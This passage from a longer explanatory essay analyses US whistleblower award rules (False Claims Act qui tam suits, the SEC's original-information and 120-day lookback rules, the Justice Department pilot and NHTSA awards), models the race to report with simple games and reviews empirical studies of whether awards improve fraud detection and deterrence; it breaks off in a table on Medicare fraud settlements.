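The decision leaves two constitutional arguments for Mizelle to consider. One is that the President cannot supervise relators closely enough to ensure that the laws are properly enforced. The other is that only the executive branch may bring such cases. Crowell's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality*, a law firm's summary, notes that similar arguments are pending in the Third Circuit. The appeal there is from a judgment of more than $1.6 billion, the largest ever won under the Act without the government's participation. That court has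 heard the case but referred it to mediation, so it may never rule. The issue is also before the Fifth Circuit, where several judges have questioned the court's 2001 decision upholding qui tam suits.

At least three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the question, and four must agree before the court takes a case. The court often steps in when appeals courts disagree, but Chenery (2026) points out in *What The 11th Circ.'s Qui Tam Ruling Left Unanswered* that the Eleventh Circuit agreed with every other circuit that had considered the appointments argument. Employees could therefore still bring qui tam suits in mid-November 2026. If the Supreme Court ever abolished these suits, the SEC's programme would probably survive, because SEC whistleblowers do not sue on the government's behalf.

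### The SEC's looser test

The SEC considers whether a whistleblower told it something new and whether that helped, rather than who was first to file in court. Rule 21F-4 defines original information and appears in eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, as *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*.

Under the rule, a whistleblower's own knowledge means facts that she did not get from public sources. She need not have seen the fraud herself, since facts she learned in conversation also count. Her own analysis can start from public documents if it reveals something not generally known. For example, a mathematician who has never worked at a fund can qualify by showing that its published returns are impossible. Information that comes exclusively from the media does not count unless the whistleblower was a source for the story.

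A whistleblower can still qualify as an "original source" in two cases when the SEC already knows something about the matter. The term has a slightly different meaning in the False Claims Act. She qualifies if the SEC got her information from someone who got it from her. If the SEC knew only some of the facts, she also qualifies for any material information she adds.

A whistleblower must show that her information led to the SEC's success, and the test depends on whether the conduct is already under investigation. If nobody is investigating it, her tip must be specific, credible and timely enough to make staff start. If the SEC or another authority already is, her tip must have "significantly contributed to the success of the action". The second test is usually harder to meet, because investigators might have won without her. She can avoid it by pointing them to different conduct. For example,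 if staff are looking only at false accounts and she reports bribery, she can qualify in the same way as someone whose tip starts an investigation.

An employee can therefore lose her award if her company discloses the problem to the SEC before she does. If the company learned of the problem from her internal report, she can still receive credit for the information it passes on and for the results of any investigation she prompted, provided she also reports to the SEC in time.

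A whistleblower must also come forward voluntarily, which means reporting before investigators question her or her lawyer about the matter. Requests from Congress, other federal authorities and state attorneys general count as well as those from the SEC. Her report still qualifies as voluntary if she had already volunteered the same information to one of these authorities before the SEC asked. An employee who is still deciding whether to report when an investigator emails her may lose the award, even if she would have reported within hours. Compliance staff, internal auditors and directors who learn of a fraud through their duties generally cannot claim an award using that information, even if they report it first. There are exceptions, for instance where investors are likely to suffer substantial harm.

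### Three colleagues and a newspaper

Suppose a listed company makes engine parts for the US Army and charges for safety inspections that it never carries out. It reports the payments as legitimate revenue, so it also deceives its investors. Three colleagues know about the fraud, but none of them tells the company or the other two.

On day 1, Alice reports that the inspections do not happen. She can name the contracts but has no documents. On day 20, Ben reports the same fraud and hands over the forged inspection records. On day 40, a newspaper publishes the story. On day 60, Carla, who attended the meeting where the managers planned the scheme, comes forward. Under the False Claims Act, reporting means filing a qui tam suit and giving the government the evidence. For the SEC, it means sending a tip. For cartel leniency, the equivalent is three companies confessing to the same cartel on those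 days.

| Rule | Alice, day 1 | Ben, day 20 | Carla, day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cartel leniency | Immunity | No immunity | No immunity |
| False Claims Act, while Alice's suit is pending | Eligible | Blocked | Blocked |
| False Claims Act, after a court dismisses Alice's suit | No award from that suit | Can probably sue again | Can sue again if she materially adds to the story or the government objects to dismissal |
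| SEC | Eligible | Eligible if his records significantly help | Eligible if her account significantly helps and nobody questioned her first |

Ben gets no reward under the False Claims Act because Alice's suit blocks his claim, even though he reported before the newspaper did and his records may decide the case. The government can still interview him and use the records, but he has no financial reason to provide evidence. The colleagues could have avoided this by suing together, as Stein and Bone did, but each would have had to risk telling the others.

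If a court dismisses Alice's suit for lack of detail, Ben can file a new one. The newspaper story is public by then, but Ben told the government what he knew through his blocked suit on day 20, before the story appeared, and this should make him an original source. Carla lacks this protection, so she must show that her account of the meeting materially adds to the story, and she must give it to the government before she sues again. If she cannot, her suit survives only if the government objects to its dismissal.

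Under the SEC's rules, all three might share one award. Alice's tip starts the investigation. Ben's records prove that the inspections were false, and Carla's account of the meeting shows that the managers knew. The newspaper story does not disqualify Carla, because she learned about the plan at the meeting and not from the story. The SEC could give Ben more than Alice if his records mattered more. But if he had brought no records and only repeated what Alice said, he would receive nothing.

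Now suppose the company confesses privately to the Justice Department and the SEC on day 10 and hands over the forged records. Alice keeps her place under both schemes. Ben was already blocked under the False Claims Act, and now he has lost most of his claim at the SEC too, unless his copies show something the company left out. Carla may be better off than Ben, because the managers have an obvious reason to leave the meeting out of their confession.

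### What the race achieves and what it costs

The main argument for favouring the first reporter is that it encourages people to report sooner. The employee in the earlier example could earn $6 million by reporting a growing fraud today or $8 million by waiting a year. If only the first reporter is paid, and the chance that a colleague reports during that year is *q*, waiting is worth (1 − *q*) × $8 million on average. This is less than $6 million once *q* exceeds 25 percent, so a moderate fear of being beaten is enough to make her report now.

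Under a looser rule she might still receive, say, $2 million as the second reporter. Waiting is then worth (1 − *q*) × $8 million + *q* × $2 million, and she reports today only if *q* exceeds one third. The looser rule pays late reporters more, which gives everyone slightly more reason to wait. Neither rule gives an employee a reason to hurry if she believes that nobody else knows. A race is therefore less useful when few other people could make the report, which is when an insider's report is most valuable.

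First-to-report rules also keep the government from paying twice for the same facts or paying for facts that anyone could have looked up, and they spare the company from defending several suits over one fraud. These protections matter more as the number of suits grows. According to National Law Review, the Justice Department received a record 980 qui tam complaints in fiscal 2024, nearly 1,300 in 2025, and over 780 by just past the middle of fiscal 2026. The last figure comes from a Justice Department notice about data miners, who look for signs of fraud in large data sets. A data miner who files first with a broad complaint could block an insider who knows how the fraud worked, although the public disclosure bar may stop the data miner if the data came from a federal report.

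The most obvious drawback is that people report before they are ready. Suppose another month of collecting documents would double an employee's chance of winning. If only the first suit counts, waiting improves her odds as long as the chance that a colleague files first is below one half. If the chance is higher, she does better to file a thin complaint at once, even though the government would prefer the thorough one. Courts limit this by requiring plaintiffs to describe a fraud in some detail. A plaintiff who proceeds without the government may also have to pay the company's legal fees if her claim is clearly frivolous.

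The other drawback is that people like Ben go unpaid, which gives the next person with good documents a reason to keep quiet as soon as she suspects that somebody else has filed. In a complicated fraud this can be expensive for the government, because the person who notices the problem first is often not the one who can prove it.

The SEC's approach avoids much of this, but its outcomes are harder to predict. Under the False Claims Act, a lawyer who has both complaints can usually tell which came first and make a fair guess about whether they overlap, though the seal may delay the answer. At the SEC, Ben has to guess what staff already knew on day 20 and how much his records will help them. Alice's share is also uncertain, because every later reporter who adds something useful may reduce it.

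## How the race affects internal reporting, and the rules meant to soften it

A company needs time to read an internal report, interview people and decide what to do. Meanwhile, a colleague may take the same facts to the government and claim the award. Regulators have tried several ways to keep employees from going straight to the authorities because of this risk, but each has gaps.

### What waiting costs

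Suppose an engineer learns that her company forges safety certificates. She tells its compliance office, which takes four months to investigate. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that somebody else reports the forgery to the government, the chance that she can still be first after four months is 0.95⁴, or 81 percent. If being first is worth $2 million and being second is worth nothing, waiting costs her about $370,000 on average.

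If the risk is 10 percent a month, her chance of still being first falls to 66 percent. If the risk stays at 5 percent but the investigation lasts a year, her chance falls to 54 percent.

Her own report may also raise the risk that someone else reports first. When investigators interview her colleagues and copy their files, people who had never thought about the certificates learn that there is a problem. If the monthly risk doubles to 10 percent after the first month, she has a 69 percent chance of still being first after four months.

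The False Claims Act comes close to this all-or-nothing case while a colleague's suit is pending. An employee would lose less at the SEC, because the second person to report can still earn some reward. Many people would also accept some loss to see a problem fixed quietly.

### Two colleagues and one award

The effect is stronger when two people know about the same fraud and each has to guess what the other will do. The following game illustrates this with invented numbers.

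Dana and Erik can each report to the company and wait, or go to the government immediately. The award is worth 10 to whoever reports to the government first, and they split it if they tie. Legal fees and career damage reduce the payoff from going to the government by 2. If both wait, the company fixes the problem, which is worth 4 to each of them. If only one waits, that person gets nothing.

If only one of them reports externally, that person therefore earns 10 − 2 = 8, and if both do, each earns 5 − 2 = 3. Dana's result comes first in each cell.

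| | Erik stays inside | Erik goes outside |
|---|---|---|
| Dana stays inside | 4, 4 | 0, 8 |
| Dana goes outside | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If Erik stays inside, Dana earns 8 by going out and 4 by staying. If Erik goes out, she earns 3 by going out and nothing by staying. She earns more by going out in either case, and so does Erik. So both go out and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 4 each if both had stayed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trusting each other would not be enough to solve this, because each would still gain by breaking a promise to wait.

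The table includes only what Dana and Erik gain. If the company would cover up the problem, investors and the public are better off when Dana and Erik report it externally. A rule that keeps reports inside the company is useful only where the company acts on them.

### How a lookback changes the game

A lookback period lets an employee who has reported internally go to the government later and keep the date of her internal report. Suppose Dana and Erik both report to the company on day 1, and each has 120 days to report to the government. If Dana goes to the government on day 10, Erik can still go before day 120. The government treats both as having reported on day 1, so they split the award and earn 3 each.

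| | Erik stays inside | Erik goes outside |
|---|---|---|
| Dana stays inside | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Dana goes outside | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Dana no longer gains by going outside first, since she would earn 3 instead of 4, and the same is true of Erik. Both staying inside is now an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing course alone. Both going outside is also an equilibrium, but staying inside never earns either of them less than going outside.

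Waiting is the better choice even if the company is unlikely to fix the problem. If the company fixes it with probability *f*, and the two of them go to the government before the deadline when it fails, waiting is worth 4*f* + 3(1 − *f*), or 3 + *f*, which is more than 3 for any chance of a fix. Without the lookback, even a certain fix would have to be worth more than 8 to keep Dana from going to the government.

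Under an SEC rule, an employee who reports through her company's internal whistleblower, legal or compliance procedures and sends the same information to the SEC within 120 days can have her claim dated from the internal report. The agency first proposed 90 days, according to Cooley, and extended the period in its final rules.

In real cases, unlike in the game, colleagues seldom report on the same day. If Dana tells the compliance office on day 1 and Erik tells it on day 5, Dana is ahead, and a third colleague who goes straight to the SEC on day 3 is ahead of Erik. The lookback therefore makes colleagues compete partly to report internally first. Companies should welcome this because they hear about problems sooner.

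Erik also has to know that Dana has reported to the SEC, but the SEC keeps whistleblowers' identities confidential and Dana has no reason to tell him. He can protect himself only by sending his own tip before day 120, even if the company is investigating honestly and needs five months. A careful employee would therefore treat the lookback more as a deadline for reporting to the SEC than as permission to wait.

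Some employers must at least tell employees how an investigation is going. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, requires them to run an anonymous internal channel for staff who work on certain safety risks and to send monthly updates to those who use it, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026). An employee would receive three or four updates before day 120, which would help her estimate *f*. SB 53 doesn't itself pay awards, so the updates help in a race only if her report also falls under a programme that does.

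Proof can also be a problem. The rule, as reproduced in the eCFR, requires the whistleblower to establish the date of her internal report to the SEC's satisfaction, and the SEC may ask her employer to confirm it. An employee could struggle to do this if she called an anonymous hotline and kept no record, or if she only mentioned the fraud to her manager over lunch and the company's procedures don't treat managers as a reporting channel.

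Missing the deadline does not cancel a claim, but the whistleblower loses the earlier date. In a 2025 award order, the SEC found that a claimant whose information had reached another agency through a news reporter could not use the lookback, because the claimant's tip to the SEC came more than 120 days later. The same rule applies to someone who waits more than 120 days after an internal report.

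If investigators contact an employee during the wait, her tip may no longer count as voluntary. The SEC makes an explicit exception for people who had already told another authority, but not for those who had told only their employer. The lookback may cover them because it moves the date of the tip, but the rule does not state this. The Justice Department's rule for its own awards is clearer. An employee who reported internally first can still qualify if she answers the prosecutors' questions within 120 days of that report.

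Even when the lookback works perfectly, it removes a penalty for waiting to go to the SEC but doesn't reward employees who wait. An employee can email the compliance office and then report to the SEC ten minutes later. She gets credit for the internal report and doesn't risk losing her place, but her company has only ten minutes to act before the SEC is told.

### Credit for what the company finds

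An employee who reports internally may gain from her company's own investigation. Suppose she reports false invoices at one factory, and the company finds the same fraud at five others and discloses all six to the SEC. If she sends her own tip within 120 days of her internal report, she can receive credit for all six. Cooley points out that this could earn her a larger award than her own facts alone would.

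In principle, this is the SEC's most useful incentive, because a company can search its own records far faster than an employee can. But the company can choose to correct its accounts and disclose nothing. The employee then has only her own information about one factory, and the SEC may never open a case.

Disclosure by the company can also reduce her award, which is a percentage of what the company pays. Suppose it would have paid $50 million after an investigation but pays $20 million because it came forward and cooperated. At 20 percent, her award falls from $10 million to $4 million. Her expected award would still be higher if the disclosure made a successful case more than two and a half times as likely.

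Her deadline does not depend on the company's progress. If she waits for the final findings and they arrive on day 150, she loses both the earlier date and the credit.

### A larger share for using internal channels

The SEC has not set a fixed increase in a whistleblower's share for using internal channels, so she cannot know how much more she would receive by reporting internally first.

Without a lookback, the increase would need to be considerable. An engineer with an 81 percent chance of staying first would need a share of about 24.6 percent to match a guaranteed 20 percent. With the lookback, a smaller increase might be enough, but only in cases where the share can still rise. In the smaller cases where the SEC already presumes a full 30 percent, whistleblowers will usually receive the same share whether or not they reported internally.

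The Department of Justice (2024) included a similar increase and a similar presumption in the guidance for its award programme. If nothing counts against a whistleblower, prosecutors presume she should receive 30 percent of the first $10 million. They also credit an internal report made at the same time as the report to the government, so an employee can qualify for the increase without giving her company any time to respond.

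### Protection during the wait

The lookback preserves an employee's priority for an award, but it does not protect her from retaliation. *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, which limited Dodd-Frank's stronger retaliation remedy to people who have told the SEC, involved an employee who had reported only internally.

Paul Somers, a vice president at the data-centre owner Digital Realty, said the company dismissed him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. He had not told the SEC, but he sued under Dodd-Frank. He pointed out that the statute also protects disclosures covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many of which are internal. Lower courts let his case go ahead, and the SEC's rule supported his reading.

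The Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously in 2018, applying the statute's narrow definition of a whistleblower to its section on retaliation. The justices also thought this reading fit the law's purpose of getting people to report to the SEC. The SEC (2020) later amended Rule 21F-2, which contains the agency's own definition of a whistleblower.

A dismissed whistleblower can recover twice as much back pay under Dodd-Frank as under Sarbanes-Oxley. Someone who earns $200,000 a year and is out of work for two years could recover $800,000 rather than $400,000, before interest and other damages. Sarbanes-Oxley also requires her to complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, whereas Dodd-Frank lets her go straight to federal court and gives her years to do so.

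An employee who reports to both her company and the SEC has Dodd-Frank protection even if her employer punishes her for the internal report and doesn't know about the SEC one. A confidential tip to the SEC is therefore an easy way to protect herself, but she has to send it before her employer retaliates. This gives a lawyer a good reason to advise against using the 120 days at all.

In the game, waiting was worth 3 + *f* and going outside at once was worth 3. If reporting only internally adds an expected loss of *r* from retaliation, waiting is worth 3 + *f* − *r*, so it is better only when *f* is greater than *r*. With an even chance of a fix (*f* = 0.5), Dana does better by going outside at once if the expected loss is more than 0.5.

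Congress has considered reversing the ruling. In 2019 the House voted 410 to 12 for a bill that would extend Dodd-Frank's protection to internal reports, but the Senate did not vote on it. Senator Charles Grassley and others have introduced similar bills since, and none appears to have become law. The case for these bills is that the SEC encourages people to report internally first, while the law gives them less protection when they do. Employers may object that employees could then claim double back pay over many ordinary workplace complaints, including ones they raise only when they expect to be dismissed.

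The Justice Department's award programme offers even less protection. In its 2024 guidance, the department asks whistleblowers to tell prosecutors about retaliation, which prosecutors can hold against the company when they decide how leniently to treat it. The guidance gives the employee no right to sue.

### Compliance and audit staff

An internal hotline would not work well if the people who ran it could claim awards for what callers told them, because they could report the information to the SEC before the callers did. The SEC therefore restricts when compliance staff, internal auditors, directors and staff of outside firms hired by the company to investigate can receive awards. They can't avoid these limits by passing the facts to a friend, because the friend's claim generally fails too.

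These people often understand a fraud best, so the SEC makes exceptions. Besides the exception for substantial harm to investors, a compliance officer can claim an award if she reasonably believes the company is obstructing an investigation. Otherwise she must wait at least 120 days after telling the audit committee, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or her supervisor. If she had reason to think they already knew, the 120 days start when she received the information.

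This delay fits badly with the lookback. An ordinary employee must go to the SEC within 120 days to keep her earlier date, but a compliance officer relying on the delay must wait 120 days first. Read literally, the two rules leave the compliance officer a single day to satisfy both. If she files a week later, the SEC dates her claim from that filing, and anyone who reported in the previous four months is ahead of her.

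She still has a reason to press her company to act, because she will be free to claim an award if it does nothing. But she also gains if the company is slow, which is an awkward incentive for someone who may be running the investigation.

The Justice Department's guidance copies most of this but has a broader exception for urgent dangers, covering criminal conduct that is likely to harm national security or cause imminent physical harm, as well as some financial harm. The December 2024 award rules of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, do not exclude directors, officers or compliance and audit staff at all, according to a summary on LexBlog. A car company's employees may therefore wonder whether the person who answers the hotline has a financial interest in what they say.

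### Should internal reporting be compulsory?

When the SEC wrote its rules in 2010 and 2011, many companies wanted it to require an internal report before any award. Reporting only to the SEC would then earn nothing, so neither Dana nor Erik would have to fear that the other would skip the internal report and go straight to the SEC. Companies also know enough about their own business to recognise a misunderstanding. If every employee had gone to the SEC first, its staff would have had to sort through complaints that a payroll department could have settled quickly.

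Opponents replied that the managers who receive a report may be the ones committing the fraud. Those managers could destroy documents, agree on a story or find a pretext for firing the whistleblower before the SEC learned of the fraud. Small companies might have no adequate reporting system. A requirement to report internally would also have given the SEC another reason to deny awards, and claimants would have had to argue over whether they had told the right person in the right way.

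The dispute over requiring internal reporting is largely about how often companies deal honestly with the reports they receive. If the internal fix in the game is worth 4 to each colleague, a requirement leaves both of them better off. If the company only pretends to act and the fix is worth 1, a requirement that keeps their reports internal leaves each of them 2 worse off. The SEC could not tell in advance which companies would act honestly, and the longer lookback was part of its compromise.

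In 2015, Congress made internal reporting a requirement for some whistleblower awards in the car industry. The U.S. Code's *§ 30172. Whistleblower incentives and protections* allows an employee or contractor of a car maker, parts supplier or dealership to receive 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions NHTSA collects, if these exceed $1 million. If the company has an internal reporting system that protects employees from retaliation, the whistleblower must report through it, or try to, to qualify for an award.

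An employee does not have to report internally first if she reasonably believes that doing so would lead to retaliation, or that the company already knows about the problem or is investigating it. The government can also waive the requirement for good cause. These exceptions answer most of the objections from 2011, but they also lead to more disputes. An employee who skips the internal report can't be sure that officials will later agree her belief was reasonable.

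The same law has a strict first-to-report rule. A whistleblower gets nothing if her information is based on facts that another whistleblower had already submitted, and the statute has no lookback. An employee who reports to her company first, as the law requires, can therefore lose her award to anyone who reaches the government sooner. But the law sets no waiting period, so she can report to the company in the morning and to NHTSA in the afternoon, which satisfies the requirement and keeps her place. The company then gets little of the time that the requirement was presumably meant to give it.

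### The employee's side of the Justice Department's pilot

In August 2024, the Justice Department started a three-year pilot programme that pays whistleblowers awards from money that companies forfeit in criminal and related cases. It was meant to cover misconduct that other programmes miss, such as bribery of foreign officials by companies not listed in the United States.

Whistleblowers can receive up to 30 percent of the first $100 million, after costs, and up to 5 percent of the next $400 million, so a case can pay at most $50 million. There is no guaranteed minimum. Prosecutors decide whether to pay at all, and nobody can appeal their decision. Individual victims of the crime must be fully compensated first, so in a fraud with many victims, there may be nothing left for the whistleblower.

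The pilot also has a 120-day lookback, which the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) describes as a safe harbour that lets an employee wait without losing her place in line. In the 2024 guidance, however, the lookback covered only an employee whose company later gave prosecutors her information or the results of an investigation she had prompted. Unless the department dropped that condition when it revised the programme in May 2025, an employee whose company tells prosecutors nothing could still lose her place to a colleague.

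The rule strongly favours people who report internally. Suppose two employees know about a bribe. One reports it to the company, which tells prosecutors two months later. She keeps her claim if she contacts the department in time. Her colleague, who told nobody, has probably lost his, because prosecutors now have the information from another source.

By October 2026, the programme had widened to include fraud against the United States, customs fraud, sanctions breaches and immigration offences by companies, according to the Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* page. The original guidance excluded anyone who could have claimed an award under another scheme. Sidley's *DOJ Loosens the Whistleblower Program’s Bar on “Other Program” Claimants* reports that the department has removed this automatic exclusion, and the firm expects lawyers to send the same tip to several agencies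 at once.

It is less clear whether employees can collect the money. More than two years after the launch, the department's page still listed the forms for claiming an award as "available soon". The department has probably paid few people, if any, so employees are responding to the promise of an award rather than a record of payments.

### The employer's side of the race

Companies also have a reason to reach prosecutors first. The Justice Department declines to prosecute a company that discloses its own misconduct, cooperates fully and corrects the problem, if there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims. Normally it must disclose the misconduct before the department learns of it, so it could lose this leniency if an employee reports first.

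When the department launched the pilot, Lisa Monaco told companies and employees that "with very few exceptions, you need to be first in the door" (*Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks*). The approach resembles cartel leniency, except that a company now risks being reported by its own staff as well as by its co-conspirators.

A strict race could have discouraged companies from confessing. A company that received an internal report might assume that the employee had already told prosecutors and that it was too late to earn leniency. Perkins Coie's *DOJ Announces Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* suggests that the Department of Justice may have had this outcome in mind when it made an exception. If an employee reports both internally and to prosecutors, the company can still qualify for leniency by disclosing within 120 days of the internal report, even if the employee went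 to prosecutors first. The department kept this exception in its May 2025 *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*.

In March 2026 the department replaced that policy with one covering nearly all corporate criminal cases, except those on competition law. A company must now disclose "as soon as reasonably practicable" and within 120 days. Mondaq's *DOJ Doubles Down and Commits to Departmentwide Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes that prosecutors could decide that a disclosure on day 90 was too late. National Law Review adds that the company may have to disclose before finishing its own investigation.

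The table shows how the order of events affects a company that cooperates, puts things right and has no aggravating circumstances.

| Order of events | Likely result for the company |
|---|---|
| An employee reports internally on day 1, and the company discloses on day 30. Nobody else has told prosecutors. | No prosecution |
| The employee also tells prosecutors on day 30. The company discloses on day 90. | No prosecution, unless it could reasonably have disclosed sooner |
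| The employee tells prosecutors on day 30, and they contact the company on day 45. | The company loses the exception |
| The employee tells prosecutors on day 30. The company discloses in good faith on day 130. | A reduced fine under a non-prosecution agreement |
| The employee tells only prosecutors. The company later discloses in good faith. | A reduced fine under a non-prosecution agreement |

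A company that comes forward in good faith but narrowly misses the conditions for avoiding a fine gets 50 to 75 percent off the bottom of its fine range, according to Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The 2025 policy had fixed the discount at 75 percent. If the bottom of the range is $40 million, the company pays $10 million to $20 million, whereas it would pay no fine if it met all the conditions.

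Defence lawyers writing for Bloomberg Law argued that the exception in effect obliges companies to report within 120 days. That slightly overstates it, because a company can still stay silent and hope not to be caught. Suppose it made $15 million from a crime. Disclosing would cost it that $15 million, while getting caught would cost $55 million, because it would also owe the $40 million fine. It can expect to save money by disclosing if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 27 percent. If it expects to halve the fine by cooperating after it is caught, getting caught would cost only $35 million, and the threshold rises to 43 percent. Leniency for companies that cooperate only after being caught therefore weakens their incentive to disclose.

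An internal report makes the company think it more likely that someone else will reach prosecutors first. At least one employee knows what happened and could earn money by telling them, and the company cannot find out whether she already has. Its best response is to take the report seriously at once, but it may then have to confess, and perhaps accuse particular people, before it understands the facts.

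Lawyers for companies worry more about employees who never use the hotline. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) warns that the pilot makes employees more likely to go to prosecutors without telling their company, because they earn nothing for facts that the department already has. The firm advises companies, and its prediction gives little weight to the lookback. The pilot also gives companies a new reason to want internal reports, because the 120-day window opens only when somebody reports internally. If an employee goes only to prosecutors, her company may first hear of the problem from them. A company can reduce that risk by making its hotline safer and quicker to use.

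The department's newest programme may have the opposite effect. In October 2026 it began offering $10,000 to $30,000 for tips about fraud in health care and government benefits, payable once prosecutors bring charges and make them public. Ballard Spahr's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program Offering Payouts Before Convictions* tells companies to expect tips to reach prosecutors earlier. The sums are too small to tempt a senior executive, but a hospice nurse or a benefits clerk might prefer $20,000 soon to a small chance of a much larger award years later. Compliance and audit staff face limits under this programme too, with an exception that opens 120 days after an internal report.

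## What the evidence shows about detecting and deterring misconduct

Supporters of awards expect more insiders to report misconduct, and fewer companies to commit it once managers know that their staff could profit from exposing them.

The number of cases is a poor test of whether awards improve detection or deterrence, because nobody can count the frauds that stay hidden. Suppose companies commit 1,000 frauds a year and the authorities learn of one in ten, which gives 100 cases. If a new award doubles the chance of detection and deters a fifth of the frauds, fraud falls to 800 but cases rise to 160. Cases would also rise to 160 if the award did nothing and companies committed 1,600 frauds.

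Researchers have tried to work around this problem by comparing industries with and without awards, and courts where awards grew with courts where they did not. They have also looked for signs of fraud in accounts and medical bills, which cover both honest and dishonest companies.

### Industries with and without awards

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits, excluding those that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first revealed the fraud. In 152 cases, someone other than the company did. Employees revealed 17 percent of these, auditors about 11 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

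The test of awards compares health care with other industries. The government pays for much of health care, so employees who report fraud there can often seek an award through a qui tam suit. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 health care frauds (41 percent), but only 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14 percent). Health care is also heavily regulated, and its companies might have fewer layers of management, which would let more employees see what executives do. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for both factors.

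A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, but it depends on a handful of people. Donald McLendon appears on the list of whistleblowers twice, for frauds at two health care companies. Another person on the list, a vice president of HealthSouth, filed no suit and may have come forward to limit his own legal liability. If outsiders had exposed two of the seven frauds first, the employees' share would have been 29 percent, and chance could reasonably explain the gap.

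The share of frauds that employees expose also depends on how many other people expose. Short sellers, who profit when a stock price falls, exposed 16 percent of the frauds outside health care and none within it. For that reason alone, employees would have a larger share in health care even if they reported no more often there.

The same data allow a rough comparison between paying whistleblowers and only protecting them. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced protection without awards in 2002, the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18 to 13 percent. This is weak evidence against protection, because the later group includes only five employees and auditors became much more active at the same time.

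### Courts where awards grew

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, had far more cases and a better comparison. They studied 5,138 qui tam suits from 1994 to 2012 and used three appeals court rulings that made such suits more valuable in some parts of the country:

- In 1994 the Ninth Circuit limited the government's power to block a settlement in a suit it had not joined.
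- In 2002 the Eighth Circuit allowed damages above the amount in the original complaint.
- In a case from 2007, the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far larger than the damage.

The researchers compared the change in suits in these courts with the change elsewhere over the same years. A company is unlikely to start cheating because its regional appeals court has made whistleblowing more profitable, so if suits increase there and not elsewhere, it is probably because more people are reporting.

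Courts received 6.9 percent more suits after such a ruling, or about one extra suit per district every five years, since the average district received fewer than three a year. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average suit. The share of suits it joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3 percent, which seems to mean percentage points. Dey and colleagues concluded that money brought out useful information and not mainly worthless claims.

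The evidence that reporting increased is more convincing than the evidence that its quality improved. On average, 18.5 percent of suits had settled. If that share rose by three points, 100 suits with 18 or 19 settlements became 107 suits with 23. The seven extra suits would then have produced four or five extra settlements, a rate far above the average. Perhaps the people whom the money persuaded had unusually strong evidence, but the rulings may also have made ordinary suits easier to settle. The 1994 ruling did so directly, and the researchers note that it gave the Justice Department a reason to join more suits, to stop whistleblowers and companies from making deals at its expense. The shares of suits that settled and that the department joined could therefore both have risen without any improvement in what whistleblowers knew. A longer investigation may also mean that a tip is valuable,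 or only that it is complicated.

Whistleblowers can often choose where to sue, so the researchers checked whether the new suits had moved from other courts. They found no fall in suits elsewhere, but could not include about 2,500 suits from the period that were still under seal.

They also estimated that whistleblowers' later incomes were 7 to 9 percent below those of similar colleagues, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. They put the expected award at about $140,000, which would cover more than 20 years of such losses. But that award is an average over all suits, and most whistleblowers in the sample received nothing.

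### Signs of fraud in company accounts

Testing whether awards deter fraud is harder than testing whether they prompt reports. Berger and Lee explain in a summary of their research that Dodd-Frank applied to all US public companies at almost the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group.

Some states have their own False Claims Acts, under which a person can earn an award for exposing accounting fraud at a company in which the state's pension fund has invested. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) uses these laws to form a partial comparison group, separating companies that were already exposed to them between 2008 and 2010 from those that were not. If awards deter fraud, the SEC's whistleblower programme should have changed behaviour most at the companies that were not already exposed.

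The researchers measured behaviour with the F-score, which uses a company's published accounts to estimate how likely it is to be misstating them. The score can be calculated for every company, whether or not it is caught. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*, scores fell further at the newly exposed companies after Dodd-Frank took effect, by up to 22 percent. Lee's earlier doctoral thesis examined only the state laws, which states adopted at different times between 1987 and 2010. It found that exposure to one of these laws reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent.

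The two results support each other, though they share an author and a method. Their main weakness is that the F-score measures warning signs rather than fraud. A manager who expects scrutiny might clean up the figures that look suspicious and hide the problem elsewhere. The 22 percent figure is the top of a range. Companies that attract state pension funds may also differ from other companies in ways that affected their accounts after the financial crisis.

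Zhu and Wiedman (2017), in *Do the SEC Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting?*, looked for a milder kind of misconduct. Much of a company's profit consists of accruals, which are income and costs that it records before cash is paid or received. Managers have some freedom in estimating accruals and can use it to make results look better. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) describes a model that predicts accruals from a company's cash flows, revenue and equipment. Accruals that differ from the prediction may be a sign of manipulation.

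The researchers concluded that the programme deters aggressive financial reporting. This extends the evidence beyond outright fraud, but an unexplained accrual can also be an honest estimate in an unusual year. Other Dodd-Frank reforms and the recovery from the financial crisis could have changed companies' accounts at the same time, so the result is more persuasive alongside Berger and Lee's than on its own.

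### What Medicare stopped paying

Medicare's payment records allow a more direct measure because they show what the government spent on each kind of treatment before and after a whistleblower sued. Leder-Luis (2023) used them in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* to study the four largest groups of successful suits he could trace in the data.

| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Comparison |
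|---|---|---|
| Hospitals manipulated their costs to collect extra "outlier" payments for expensive patients | Over $900 million | Other broad types of Medicare payment |
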